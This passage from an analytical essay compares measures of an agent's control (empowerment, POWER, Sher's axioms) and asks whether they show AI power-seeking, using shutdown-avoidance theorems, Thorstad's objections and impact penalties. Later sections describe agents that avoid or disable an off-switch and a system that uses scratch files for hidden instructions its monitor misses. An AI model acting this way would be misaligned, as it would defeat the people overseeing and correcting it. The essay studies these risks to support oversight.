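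High empowerment thus guarantees some influence. If an agent's measured empowerment is 0.32 bits, the agent must be able to change the outcome's probability by at least 0.25.

A low empowerment guarantees much less about influence. Among switches with an influence of ½, A has the lowest empowerment and B the highest, and the ratio between the highest and lowest possible empowerment grows sharply as influence shrinks. A program with one guess among a thousand possible passwords has an influence of 0.001, the same as a voter who can raise a candidate's chance of winning from 49.95 to 50.05 per cent. But the program has about 0.00053 bits of empowerment, over 700 times the voter's 0.0000007, because getting into the server proves that it guessed right, while an observer can infer almost nothing about one person's vote from the election result. The voter would need an influence of about 0.027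 to match the program's empowerment.

### More control without more supporters

The symmetry order ranks switch A above switch C, although A's hull (0.25 to 0.75) contains neither C's hull (0 to 0.4) nor its relabelled copy (0.6 to 1). So the symmetry order can rank pairs that the permutation argument does not.

Such a ranking has this extra reach, but it does not measure how many goals favour each option. An agent that wants the light on takes switch A, and an agent that wants it off takes switch C. Half the permutations favour each switch, but A has more POWER because it improves the first agent's chances by 0.35, while C improves the second agent's by only 0.25.

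Sher calls wanting the light off a *partial* justification for preferring C, because it becomes a reason to prefer A if we swap "on" and "off". A supporter of the guaranteed winner has a similar reason to prefer a rigged election, even though it gives her no power. Sher therefore doesn't count such reasons against a ranking.

### Why empowerment breaks independence

With two outcomes, Sher's five axioms permit only the ranking by influence, apart from a trivial one that ties every menu. Since empowerment ranks the switches differently, it must break at least one axiom. It satisfies four of them:

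- It gives every menu a number, so it can always compare two menus consistently.
- Small changes in the probabilities make only small changes in capacity.
- An extra action can't reduce capacity, because the agent can leave it out.
- Relabelling the results doesn't change how much they reveal.

Only independence is left. Squared goal attainment satisfies the other four axioms too, so it must fail in the same place.

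Switches A and B also show the failure directly. Each is a perfect switch half the time and gives no choice otherwise. Having no choice is always worth 0 bits, so independence requires A and B to rank equally, but A has 0.19 bits and B has 0.32.

Empowerment treats them differently because a chance result can look like a chosen one. Suppose the agent found out afterwards whether its choice had counted. The light would then give 1 bit of information about the action when the choice had counted, and none otherwise. The switches would have 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 bits of empowerment, the same numbers as their influence. The same holds for any two-outcome menu, because we can describe it as a perfect switch that the agent has with probability equal to the menu's influence.

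The mechanism determines whether there is any such fact to find out. Switch A might instead do what the agent chose three times in four and the opposite otherwise. An agent that learned whether the switch had done what it chose could always work out its own action from the light, so it would have 1 bit of empowerment. It still couldn't make the light come on more than three times in four. Ann is in the same position in the matching pennies election if the later state records Bob's vote.

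### Whether this is a fault

If someone will use the light to send messages, switch C is better than switch A, because a result is more useful for that purpose when it can be traced to an action.

For control, the violation leads to odd choices. Suppose an agent has a ½ chance of getting a perfect light switch and must choose a backup beforehand in case it doesn't. One backup is a light that is stuck off. The other is a poor switch that lets the agent choose between a 40 and a 60 per cent chance of light.

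| | Stuck light | Poor switch |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment of the backup alone | 0 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Empowerment with a ½ chance of the perfect switch | 0.32 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Influence with a ½ chance of the perfect switch | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that maximises empowerment picks the stuck light. If it then fails to get the perfect switch, it would rather have the poor one, even though it had already planned for this outcome. Its first decision gave up some choice in this case so that the light would be better evidence of its action when it does get the perfect switch.

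A defender could reply that Rommeswinkel derives mutual information from axioms, so rejecting independence is at least coherent. The reversal between switches A and C also occurs without maximising the information. If the agent presses "on" and "off" equally often, A carries 0.19 bits and C carries 0.24.

Rommeswinkel's axioms avoid the conflict because Subprocess Monotonicity has a proviso about outcomes that also occur elsewhere in the game. Here "on" and "off" occur whether or not the agent gets the perfect switch. The bus example is a good argument for the proviso when the player chooses between the parts, but it doesn't explain why the proviso should also apply when chance selects the part. The agent's choice with the perfect switch remains intact whatever backup it has.

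Another defence is that reliable results help with planning. Someone with switch C knows exactly what will happen if she presses "off", and may be able to arrange other things around it. This is a real benefit, but it affects what she can achieve later, so we can count it by including those later results as outcomes in her menu, without making an exception to independence. An exponent of 2 adds the same bonus for certainty whether or not there is anything to plan.

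Violating independence is therefore a flaw in a measure of control over a single result, but not in a measure of how well an agent can send signals. It matters least when actions have nearly certain effects, because the measures then come close to counting options.

### Which axioms each measure breaks

All the measures in the next table depend only on the menu, except that distance from a default also requires a default.

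| Measure | Axioms it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of options | Continuity and independence | The count drops suddenly when two lotteries merge |
| POWER with rewards that treat states alike | None | |
| POWER with other rewards | Neutrality | If only "off" is ever rewarded, being stuck there beats being stuck elsewhere |
| Containment of futures without relabelling | Neutrality | It can't compare being locked in room A with being locked in room B |
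| Empowerment | Independence | Switches A and B |
| Squared goal attainment | Independence | Switches A and B |
| Greatest distance from a default | Independence, and neutrality unless the default treats outcomes alike | See below |

Counting options fails independence as well as continuity. The menus {0, 1} and {0, 0.5} both have two options. If we mix each half-and-half with {0, 0.5}, the first mixture has four options and the second has three, because two of its four plans give the same lottery.

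POWER satisfies the other four axioms even when it violates neutrality. Sher suggests rankings of this kind for anyone who thinks being able to elect some candidates matters more than being able to elect others. He also mentions giving more weight to the options a voter is more likely to choose, but leaves this for later work.

Oberman's measure of an AI system's own power is distance from a default, and changing the default can reverse how it ranks choices. Switch A scores half as much as switch B if the default is a 50 per cent chance that the light is on, but twice as much if the default is a 25 per cent chance. The measure also fails independence. With a default of 50 per cent, a light stuck on and a light stuck off both score 0.5. If each is mixed half-and-half with a light stuck on, the first still scores 0.5, but the second scores 0 because the mixture matches the default.

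Pivotality and mutual information under actual behaviour don't fit into the table, because two agents with the same menu can score differently on them. In matching pennies, Ann has the same menu as a voter whose ballot nobody counts in an election decided by a coin toss, but Ann is always pivotal and the voter never is. A new option can even reduce mutual information. An agent that chooses each of two certain outcomes half the time has 1 bit. If it gains a third outcome that it prefers and always chooses, its score falls to 0 bits.

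### Two certain keys or a chance of three

With three or more outcomes, measures that satisfy every axiom can still rank the same choices differently. *Neutral freedom and freedom as control* gives an example on which two neutral judges disagree. A robot can either have keys to two of three rooms for certain, or have a ⅔ chance of getting all three keys and otherwise go to a fixed room with no choice.

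Uniform POWER is ⅔ for both the gamble and the certain choice. As with Tarsney's veto and boost menus, other distributions that treat the rooms alike give different answers. If each room is independently worth 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, the gamble scores higher, at 0.214 against 0.190, but if that probability is 0.9, the certain choice does, at 0.990 against 0.966.

Empowerment is 1 bit for the certain choice and 0.82 bits for the gamble. The gamble loses some information because the robot may be in the fixed room either by choice or by default. If the later state also reveals whether the robot was offered a choice, the gamble gives log₂ 3 bits two thirds of the time, or 1.06 bits on average. The gamble then ranks higher, although the robot can't bring about anything it couldn't before. If instead the default room is random and the state doesn't reveal the offer, the gamble has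 only 0.60 bits.

To see how much the measures differ, we can replace the ⅔ with a probability q and calculate how high q must be under each measure for the gamble to match the two certain keys.

| Measure | Break-even chance of all three keys |
|---|---|
| Judge who will want one room | 0.50 |
| Empowerment, if the later state reveals the offer | 0.63 |
| Uniform POWER | 0.67 |
| Squared goal attainment, fixed default room | 0.71 |
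| Squared goal attainment, random default room | 0.72 |
| Empowerment, fixed default room | 0.77 |
| Empowerment, random default room | 0.84 |
| Judge who will want to avoid one room | 1.00 |

The symmetry order does not rank the pair when q is above ½ and below 1, and every measure's break-even point falls within that range or at its ends. So no measure contradicts the neutral judges' consensus here, although empowerment and squared goal attainment did with switches A and C. Within that range, the measures give a ranking that the axioms do not determine.

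For the two judges and uniform POWER, the break-even chance is the same whether the default room is fixed or random, and whether or not the later state records the offer. For empowerment, changing these details alone moves the break-even chance from 0.63 to 0.84, so an observer who relied on empowerment could reverse the ranking by adding one line to the robot's log.

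## Neutral between which outcomes

Empowerment, the symmetry order and POWER with independent rewards all treat outcomes alike, so an observer can use them without knowing what an agent wants. Critics of this neutrality object that some outcomes are far more valuable than others. Another problem is practical, since someone has to decide what counts as one outcome.

### A choice among bad options

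The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice* (1990) that it is absurd to separate how much freedom people have from how they value their options. He was criticizing Pattanaik and Xu's rule, which measures freedom by counting options. By that rule, a prisoner who may choose among three methods of execution has as much freedom as a graduate with three good job offers.

*Neutral freedom and freedom as control* discusses a simpler case, in which one menu contains only suffering and another only bliss. One could rank these equally because neither gives any choice. But neutrality also implies that swapping suffering and bliss makes no difference in any other menu. Adding the option of suffering would then give someone who is sure of an ordinary day as much control as adding the option of bliss. Sher points out that there are many more situations in which a person would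 or should choose bliss.

With three or more outcomes, one can rank all single-outcome menus equally and still reject neutrality. Suppose a judge will want either room A or room B, with equal probability. The room she wants will be worth 1 to her and the other 0, while room C will always be worth ½. Each room on its own is worth ½ to her on average, so she ranks all single-room menus equally. But having keys to both A and B is worth 1 to her, while having keys to A and C is worth only ¾ on average.

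Sher replies that neutrality suits some purposes, such as measuring voting power, but not a person's own taste for flexibility. A voter has as much power over the result when both candidates are dreadful as when both are excellent. He also accepts that being neutral about the alternatives itself involves value judgements.

In *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, Michael Garnett answers Sen by separating the amount of freedom from its value, just as one bag of apples can have better apples than another without having more. On this view, the prisoner has as many options as the graduate, but the prisoner's options are much less valuable.

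This separation helps someone who monitors AI systems. If a system can choose among three ways to wreck a power station, the fact that all three are terrible for people doesn't reduce its control. But the observer can't tell from the amount of control how much is at stake.

*On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value* (Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs, 2025) instead combines the two. It describes each option by its scores on several dimensions of welfare, such as nourishment and mobility, and ignores any option that another matches or beats on every dimension and beats on at least one. For someone who can walk to work, being able to hop there on one leg adds no freedom. An adjustable function then sets how much the less valuable of the remaining options count compared with the best. Discarding options this way makes sense for human welfare, where more mobility is better for almost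 anyone. But an observer who doesn't know an AI system's goal can't tell which options are worse for it, so can't discard any.

### Splitting one outcome into three

Suppose menu X gives the delivery robot keys to rooms A and B, and menu Y gives it a key to room C only. Room C has three shelves, and the robot can put the parcel on any of them. The modeller can list "the parcel is in C" as one outcome or list each shelf separately. This choice reverses the ranking of the two menus, even though the building and the robot stay the same.

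| Measure | Menu X | Menu Y, room C as one outcome | Menu Y, each shelf as an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Uniform POWER | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 1 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Squared goal attainment | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The symmetry order also reverses, because when outcomes are certain it ranks menus by how many outcomes they contain. Sher's axioms can't prevent this, because they apply only to comparisons between menus that use the same list of outcomes.

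Splitting every room equally finely puts X ahead again if A and B also have three shelves each, because X then has six outcomes and Y has three. But if room A has hooks and room B has only a bare floor, "equally finely" has no obvious meaning.

Listing more outcomes can change the result even when the robot has no control over the added details. Suppose each room has a panel of ten lights that are on or off at random, and the modeller lists each room's 1,024 patterns as separate outcomes. With keys to two such rooms, the robot's uniform POWER falls from 0.667 to about 0.505. The average of 1,024 independent rewards is almost always close to ½, so the two rooms are worth about the same under nearly every goal.

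Even with keys to three such rooms, the robot has a POWER of only about 0.508, less than it would have with two rooms without panels. A neutral judge who will want exactly one outcome still prefers the three rooms. The symmetry order therefore leaves this pair unranked, although it ranked three rooms above two when the outcomes did not include the lights. Empowerment handles this case better. It stays at 1 bit for two rooms and log₂ 3 bits for three, because the lights carry no information about what the robot did.

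Some comparisons hold no matter how the modeller lists the outcomes. If a robot has keys to A and B, giving it a key to C can't lower its score, because it can still do everything it could before, with the same results. The size of any increase depends on the list.

However, the results have to be the same. If the list also records which keys the robot holds at the end, the menus with and without the extra key have no outcome in common. To compare them, we have to match outcomes that differ only in the keys, either by ignoring the keys or by relying on neutrality.

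### When the evaluator writes the list

The evaluator's description of an AI agent's environment, such as which files exist and which messages the agent has sent, determines the list of outcomes. Suppose one program can create or delete each of twenty scratch files, and another can switch off a city's electricity. If the description includes every file, the first program can bring about 2²⁰ outcomes, or just over a million. It has 20 bits of empowerment and a uniform POWER of 0.999999. The second program has 1 bit and a POWER of ⅔.

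If the evaluator leaves out the scratch files, the first program has no measured control. An evaluator can therefore raise or lower a system's score without changing the system, and a developer who wanted a low score could get one by merging outcomes. A score means little unless the evaluator publishes the description with it.

Learning the description from data doesn't remove the problem. In Song and colleagues' test of customer-service agents, the small models' invalid commands counted as control because the learned description distinguished between the resulting error messages.

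The theorems about shutdown also depend on the description. If a robot can come to rest in any of nine rooms or in a single "off" state, avoiding shutdown is optimal under nine tenths of the ways of assigning rewards. If the robot can be switched off in any of the nine rooms and the description records which one, there are nine "on" states and nine "off" states, and avoiding shutdown is optimal under only half of the assignments. Recovering the original result requires arguing either that being off in the kitchen and being off in the hall are the same outcome, or that an active robot can change many things besides its own location.

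### Adding information about which differences matter

One repair is to weaken neutrality. Sher considers applying it only within categories of outcome, so that relabelling can swap two outcomes in the same category but not two in different categories. Suppose A and B are in one category, and room C, with or without its shelves, is in another. The modified symmetry order then doesn't rank X and Y, since a judge may care only about A and B or only about C. Splitting C no longer reverses the ranking because X and Y are unranked both before and after the split.

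To compare X and Y, we would have to decide how much each category matters. The original problem also remains inside each category. A key to A alone and a key to B alone rank equally until someone lists two shelves in B, and then the key to B ranks higher.

Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe's theory of diversity, from 2002, uses attributes in place of a list of outcomes. As Sher explains it, each attribute has a value, and a menu is worth the sum of the values of all the attributes that at least one of its options has:

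D(M) = Σ v(a), summed over every attribute a that some option in M has.

For transport, the attributes might be "fast", "cheap" and "both fast and cheap". A second, identical bus adds no attributes, while a train may add several.

In the example, suppose that being in a particular room is an attribute worth 1 and being on a particular shelf is an attribute worth w. Then X is worth 2 and Y is worth 1 + 3w. If it doesn't matter which shelf the parcel is on, w is 0 and Y stays at 1, however many outcomes the modeller lists. Y is worth more than X if w is greater than 1/3. With this measure, the modeller has to state how much the shelf matters, a judgement that was previously implicit in the choice of which outcomes to list.

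The sum is equivalent to Kreps's formula for flexibility. We can treat each attribute as a possible goal, which any option with that attribute satisfies, and make each goal's probability proportional to the attribute's value. The probability that some option on the menu satisfies the agent's goal is then proportional to D(M). Nehring had already derived an additive formula over attributes in *Preference For Flexibility And Freedom Of Choice In A Savage Framework*, and Sher extended the equivalence to menus of lotteries.

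The two interpretations use the same mathematics but need different information. To calculate flexibility, we need to know what people may come to want, but to calculate diversity, we need to judge which attributes people should be free to bring about. The citizen who would never criticise the government gets no flexibility from the right to do so, but that right can still have value as an attribute.

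Sher proposes a hybrid measure that includes both kinds of value. He proves that the hybrid must be a weighted average of the two measures it combines if it has the same mathematical form as they do and increases with each of them and with nothing else. Choosing the weight is a further value judgement.

Another repair keeps POWER but averages only over plausible goals. Garnett mentions several such proposals for people, which use either the preferences a person might come to have or those of a typical or reasonable person. Krakovna and Kramar similarly restrict an AI system's goals to those that fit its behaviour in training.

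Suppose a share s of the plausible goals assign each shelf an independent uniform reward, and the rest assign a single reward to all of room C. The POWER of Y is then ½ + s/4, while that of X stays at ⅔. Y has more POWER than X only if more than two thirds of the plausible goals depend on the shelf.

Restricting the goals can also turn a measure of control into one of welfare. If every plausible goal assigns a value of at least 0.9 to room A and at most 0.5 to B and C, a robot locked in A scores higher than one that can choose between B and C. Sen might accept that ranking for a person's freedom, but the locked robot has no control over which room it is in.

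### Carter and Sugden on measuring freedom

All these repairs require the modeller to judge which differences matter. Philosophers disagree about whether any measure of freedom can avoid such judgements and whether it needs to.

Ian Carter, who wrote *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), thinks we can measure a person's overall freedom without valuing her particular options. In an interview with Annalisa Costella, *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021), he noted that political theorists call for "equal" or "the most extensive" liberty, which makes sense only if freedom comes in degrees. Liberals also treat freedom as a standard separate from utility or well-being, so defining it in those terms would defeat the purpose. This led Carter to ask what it means to have more or less action available, and how to tell one action from another.

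Carter proposes measuring freedom by the extent of the physical changes a person can make to her surroundings. A shopper with 21 brands of washing powder needn't have three times the freedom of one with seven, because any one brand lets her wash her clothes. Carter also doesn't count the same action twice under different descriptions, so someone who is free to drink a bottle of chianti doesn't have a further freedom to savour its bouquet.

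The physical measure seems to work well on both examples above. Shelves in one room are closer together than separate rooms, so splitting room C should add little. Cutting off a city's electricity changes far more of the physical world than deleting twenty files.

But physical extent can miss differences that people care about. Garnett compares a wine list of fifty varieties with a list of fifty merlots. The physical effects of drinking the wines are nearly the same, yet the first list is clearly more varied. Similarly, a program that can approve or refuse a payment may cause almost the same physical changes either way.

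Carter's formula also had a technical fault. Matthew Kramer pointed out that it counts combinations of actions, such as washing clothes once with each brand, and so loses the advantage Carter claimed for it. Carter later accepted that the formula was probably the source of the problem.

In 2003, Robert Sugden rejected the idea of measuring opportunity. Like John Stuart Mill, he valued opportunity as room for people to develop original ways of living. He argued that any measure must divide the possible options into kinds, and that unless the division is arbitrary, it must rely on assumptions about what people normally or reasonably want. Those assumptions, he thought, are biased against anyone who wants something new. He granted that Carter's measure was coherent, but asked "why privilege physics?" when a biologist or an artist would divide up the same changes differently.

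In 2015 Carter replied that Sugden had confused two requirements. A measure is *value-independent* if we can justify it without appealing to any values, and *value-neutral* if it doesn't imply that one ethical outlook is better than another. Carter claims only that his measure is value-neutral, and admits that it isn't value-independent, since he defends it by appeal to autonomy and progress.

Garnett thinks this reply misreads Sugden, whose point was that Mill's own reasons require more neutrality than any measure can provide. But Garnett agrees with Carter's conclusion. If we have reasons to value opportunity, we can use them to work out what kind of opportunity we value and to choose between measures. The dispute is then about which measure is best, not whether one is possible.

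Garnett's own proposal combines the value of particular freedoms, their variety and their number. He includes variety because our judgements about value may be wrong. If someone is sure that a blue car is the best way to travel, adding a train to their options protects them against error better than adding a red car.

But judgements of variety also depend on our interests. We think a choice between becoming a poet and becoming a baseball pitcher is broader than one between two positions in a baseball team. Someone who sorted careers by their first letter would put poets and pitchers together. Garnett therefore keeps a pure count of options as a hedge, in case our way of sorting them is wrong.

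This is a good argument for giving some weight to distinctions we consider trivial, but the count still needs a unit. Suppose the count has weight w and variety has weight 1 − w. The count treats the three shelves as three options, while variety treats them as one. X then scores 2 and Y scores 1 + 2w, so Y overtakes X once the count has more than half the weight. If the modeller can split a shelf into left and right halves, even a small weight on the count puts Y ahead. Garnett relies on work like Carter's to define the unit.

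### Whether a repaired measure is still goal-neutral

An observer can use any of the repaired measures without knowing the agent's actual goal, so they work even on a system that hides it. The measures also don't have to favour one side in a dispute about values. Garnett notes that people who disagree bitterly about abortion can agree that a choice between contraception and abortion is broader than a choice between two packets of contraceptives. Likewise, people who disagree about the dangers of AI could probably agree that twenty scratch files offer less variety than a file, a bank account and a power supply.

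But the repaired measures are no longer neutral about which differences between outcomes matter, and Sugden's objection is strong here. Suppose the evaluator gives scratch files no weight because no plausible goal depends on them, and the system uses them to leave instructions for its later runs. If the list of outcomes includes the files but not what the later runs do, the measure does not count this control. The unrepaired measures would count it, along with every trivial difference the evaluator had listed.

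The right fix therefore depends on what the observer wants to know. Someone worried about harm can reasonably weight outcomes by how much they matter to people, regardless of the system's goals. But to claim that control would help the system achieve its goals, whatever they are, the observer has to consider the differences between outcomes that might matter for those goals. In that case, it is safer to calculate the measure with several lists of outcomes and rely most on comparisons that give the same result with every list.

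## From a measure of control to evidence of power-seeking

Suppose an observer has listed the outcomes, chosen a measure, and found that a program's control rose when it fetched the password to a second server. Whether the program was seeking power depends on more than this. There are three separate claims here:

- *Gain*: the action raised the program's control.
- *Usefulness*: most goals the program might have would favour the action.
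- *Motive*: the program took the action because control would help with some further goal.

The measures of control quantify how much control an agent gains, while the relabelling theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* is about how useful control is. Inferring a motive from a gain in control takes two steps, and both can fail. The first is that most agents would take control because it is useful for most goals. The second is that an agent that took control therefore probably wanted it.

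### More control that most goals would avoid

A delivery robot has to choose between two corridors and can't turn back. The left corridor leads to room A. The right corridor leads to rooms B and C, and the robot can slightly affect which one it ends up in. Its menu on the right is {(0, 0.6, 0.4), (0, 0.4, 0.6)}.

The right corridor offers two different lotteries and the left offers only one, so every neutral judge rates the right corridor as giving more control, unless she is sure she will be indifferent to everything.

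Now suppose the robot only wants to avoid one of the rooms. The table shows its chance of success.

| Room to avoid | Left corridor | Right corridor |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.667 | 0.733 |

The robot goes left for two of the three rooms it might want to avoid, but the right corridor still has the higher average. Compared with going left, going right gains 1 if the robot must avoid A and loses only 0.4 in each of the other two cases.

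The same holds when the robot's influence is large. If it could choose between B and C with 99 per cent reliability, the right corridor would give it far more control, but a robot trying to avoid B or C would still prefer the certainty of A.

Other kinds of goal make the robot more likely to go right. A robot that wants to reach exactly one room goes right for two of the three rooms it might want. If each room's reward is instead drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, the robot goes left when A has the highest reward and right when A has the lowest. When A's reward is in the middle, the robot goes left only if that reward is more than 60 per cent of the way from the lowest to the highest. Overall, it goes right with probability 8/15, or about 53 per cent.

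The relabelling theorem doesn't apply to this choice, because the right corridor has no lottery that makes one room certain. An observer who finds that a choice increases neutral control still has to check whether most goals would favour that choice.

### When more power predicts a choice

Tarsney asks which definitions of power let us predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. His *random agent* maximises expected utility and picks at random between equally good options. Its utility function can come from any distribution that meets his conditions for ignorance about goals, such as treating outcomes alike.

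A ranking of menus is *weakly convergent* if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of any two menus as the lower-ranked one. It is *strictly convergent* if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked menu, and *absolutely convergent* if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every allowed distribution.

The two corridors show that the symmetry order isn't even weakly convergent. Some permitted distributions come arbitrarily close to one in which the robot's goal is always to avoid exactly one room, and under those distributions it goes left nearly two thirds of the time.

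Tarsney's own four definitions compare the convex hulls of menus.

| Definition | Menu N gives more power than menu M if | A random agent is |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | N's hull contains all of M's hull and more | more likely to choose N |
| Interiority | M's hull lies inside N's hull and doesn't touch its edge | certain to choose N |
| Permuted inclusion | N's hull contains a relabelled copy of M's hull and more | at least as likely to choose N |
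| Permuted interiority | the relabelled copy lies inside N's hull and doesn't touch its edge | more likely to choose N |

Keys to rooms A, B and C give more power than keys to A and B because they open the same two rooms and one more. A robot that likes C best takes all three keys. Any other robot is indifferent between the two sets and picks one at random. A robot with random preferences and no ties between rooms therefore takes the three keys two thirds of the time.

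In the interiority case, a robot chooses between perfect keys to all three rooms and keys that work 80 per cent of the time and otherwise send it to one of the other two rooms at random. Unless the robot is indifferent between all three rooms, it takes the perfect keys and would accept some risk to get them. A robot that wants one particular room would accept up to a 20 per cent risk of ending up in its worst room, and a robot that wants to avoid one room would accept up to 10 per cent. Tarsney considers this willingness to accept risk part of what makes the result interesting.

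He uses inclusion to defend some of the standard examples of instrumental convergence. An agent that survives can usually choose to do nothing, which leaves the world roughly as it would have been without the agent. Survival therefore keeps that lottery on the menu and adds others. Free information also never shrinks the menu. Money, energy and computing power satisfy interiority if they improve the agent's chances whatever its goal is, though this argument requires more idealisation.

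The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has objected that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful, since an ability that requires no sacrifice can never be a disadvantage. Tarsney replies that his results also show when agents will give something up to gain power, and that they cover more specific goals such as survival. The bigger limitation, which he also acknowledges, is that most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. For example, fetching a password may take time or set off an alarm, in which case neither inclusion nor interiority holds.

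The permuted definitions cover more choices but give weaker predictions, and no definition can cover every choice. Tarsney considers a measure that takes every set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent can give to that set, and averages these probabilities. This measure scores his veto menu 0.69 and his boost menu 0.65, but an agent that wants just one outcome chooses the boost menu. To predict such a choice, an observer has to know something about how the agent got its goals.

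### Thorstad's objections to the theorems

Thorstad thinks that arguments for catastrophe need an even stronger claim than that power is useful to agents or that they have an ordinary motive to seek it. They need *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue something so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), he gives three reasons why the theorems about POWER don't establish this claim.

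He first objects that the theorems show that many goals favour avoiding shutdown, not that agents will try to disempower people. A tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying. The further step from keeping options open to seizing resources is a conjecture. Gallow has even suggested that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. POWER is only the ability to achieve one's goals, so an agent could also seek it to save the whales, for example.

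Thorstad's second objection is a thought experiment called *Dreamland*. Designers replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave the network. Suppose the agent can come to rest in any of nine rooms or 91 Dreamland states, each with a different reward. Dreamland then contains the best state under 91 per cent of the ways of assigning those rewards.

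If the number of states an agent can reach predicts its behaviour, we could make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland, where they can count sheep in a great many ways. But a sophisticated agent might see that these ways are much the same and value them about equally. The number of states would then predict little, and we could no longer conclude that agents will avoid being switched off just because "off" is one state among many.

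This applies the problem of splitting one outcome into several to shutdown. Inclusion offers a partial reply because it doesn't count states. If the robot can enter Dreamland whenever it likes, staying out for now only delays entry and keeps its other options open. Adding more sheep doesn't change this. But if the robot has to choose once and for all, this reply fails and Thorstad's dilemma remains.

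His third objection is that permuted goals don't motivate anyone. He describes an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so it shuts itself down. Most ways of reassigning its values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. Similarly, someone deciding whether to help an old woman across the street could rob, blackmail or murder her instead, but the number of crimes available doesn't make the person likely to commit one.

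In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad distinguished two ways to read the claim that "most" reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. As a claim about a particular agent, it adds nothing, because an agent that maximises expected reward has already taken its uncertainty into account. As a claim about the agents designers might produce, it assumes designers could easily have produced agents with very different values, which requires evidence about how they build and train systems. Thorstad also objected that the agents in the models are clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't.

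In their work on trained agents, Krakovna and Kramar tried to supply the missing connection to training, but they assumed that all goals compatible with training are equally likely. Thorstad rejects this sort of assumption.

Tarsney instead replies that an agent might dislike seeking power, but if we know nothing about its values, we have no more reason to expect it to be averse to power than attracted to it. He adds that we should be worried even if the first superintelligent system had only a 50 per cent chance of seeking power.

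That reply suits an observer who knows nothing about the agent, but developers train systems to have some values and not others, which favours Thorstad. However, his evidence that such training will work is thin. He reports asking OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise the right response to a direct question, but not what a system would do during a long task when nobody had raised the moral issue.

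An observer who wants to know about a particular system therefore has to study what it does. The theorems can at most suggest which actions to look at first.

### Compared with doing what?

Measuring a gain in control requires a *baseline*, something the agent could have done instead. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) addressed this problem in *Conservative Agency* while designing a way to stop agents from causing side effects. They worried that an agent with a badly specified reward function might do irreversible damage before anyone could correct it.

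Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its main one. The agent pays a penalty for changing how well it could pursue them:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect under auxiliary reward function i if it takes action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The method divides the penalty by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), multiplies it by a weight λ, and subtracts the result from the agent's main reward.

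The auxiliary reward functions can be random. In small grid worlds, five of them were enough to make an agent avoid side effects that nobody had described to it. Turner and colleagues' explanation is that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others. For instance, spilling paint on a factory floor interferes with any goal that requires a clean floor.

Because the penalty sums absolute values, it measures impact rather than a difference in POWER. Suppose a robot locked in room A moves to room B, where it is also locked in. Its neutral control stays the same, but with independent uniform rewards, the move raises the average reward per step for some goals and lowers it for others, by ⅓ on average. The penalty counts both kinds of change. An observer looking for power-seeking would have to keep the signs, or harmless changes would look like gains in control.

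Turner and colleagues, with good reason, penalised improvements as well as losses in an agent's ability to pursue its auxiliary goals. An agent that hides to avoid being switched off becomes better able to pursue those goals, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it from hiding.

They compare three baselines:

- The *starting state*. With this baseline, the agent pays for changes that would have happened anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands.
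- *Inaction*, meaning the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This can create strange incentives. A robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might put the vase back afterwards, so that it breaks as it would have done without the robot.
- *Stepwise inaction*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot then has no reason to put the vase back.

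Stepwise inaction has its own problem with delayed effects. Suppose a robot will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on. Disabling the switch at once brings a penalty of only 1, because the robot could also have waited a step and disabled it then. If the penalty instead compared disabling the switch with being switched off, it would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used in their experiments. As expected, the version of their agent that learned without a model of its environment failed the off-switch test.

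Their solution is to simulate the agent acting and then doing nothing for several steps, and to compare this with a simulation in which it does nothing throughout. The robot is still on in one simulation and off in the other.

This works for the off-switch because the robot's chance to disable it soon expires. It works less well for a password that stays available, because the program could still fetch it after doing nothing for an hour. The observer could compare fetching the password with giving up the chance to fetch it, or use a shorter horizon and compare what the program could do in the next minute, say, with and without the password.

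### Control the task requires

Most useful work involves gaining some control. For example, a robot that has to collect a parcel from a locked room needs the key. A monitor that flags every gain in control would therefore flag most useful work.

Attainable utility preservation handles this with the weight λ, which sets how much impact the agent may have for a given reward. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 but ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal. The adjusted reward for finishing is therefore 1 − λ, so if λ is above 1, the agent never finishes its task.

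*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method by allowing any scoring functions in place of the auxiliary values. It also adjusts λ while the system runs, in a way that guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The guarantee can cover only outcomes that someone recognises as undesirable, which may not include a program quietly keeping a password.

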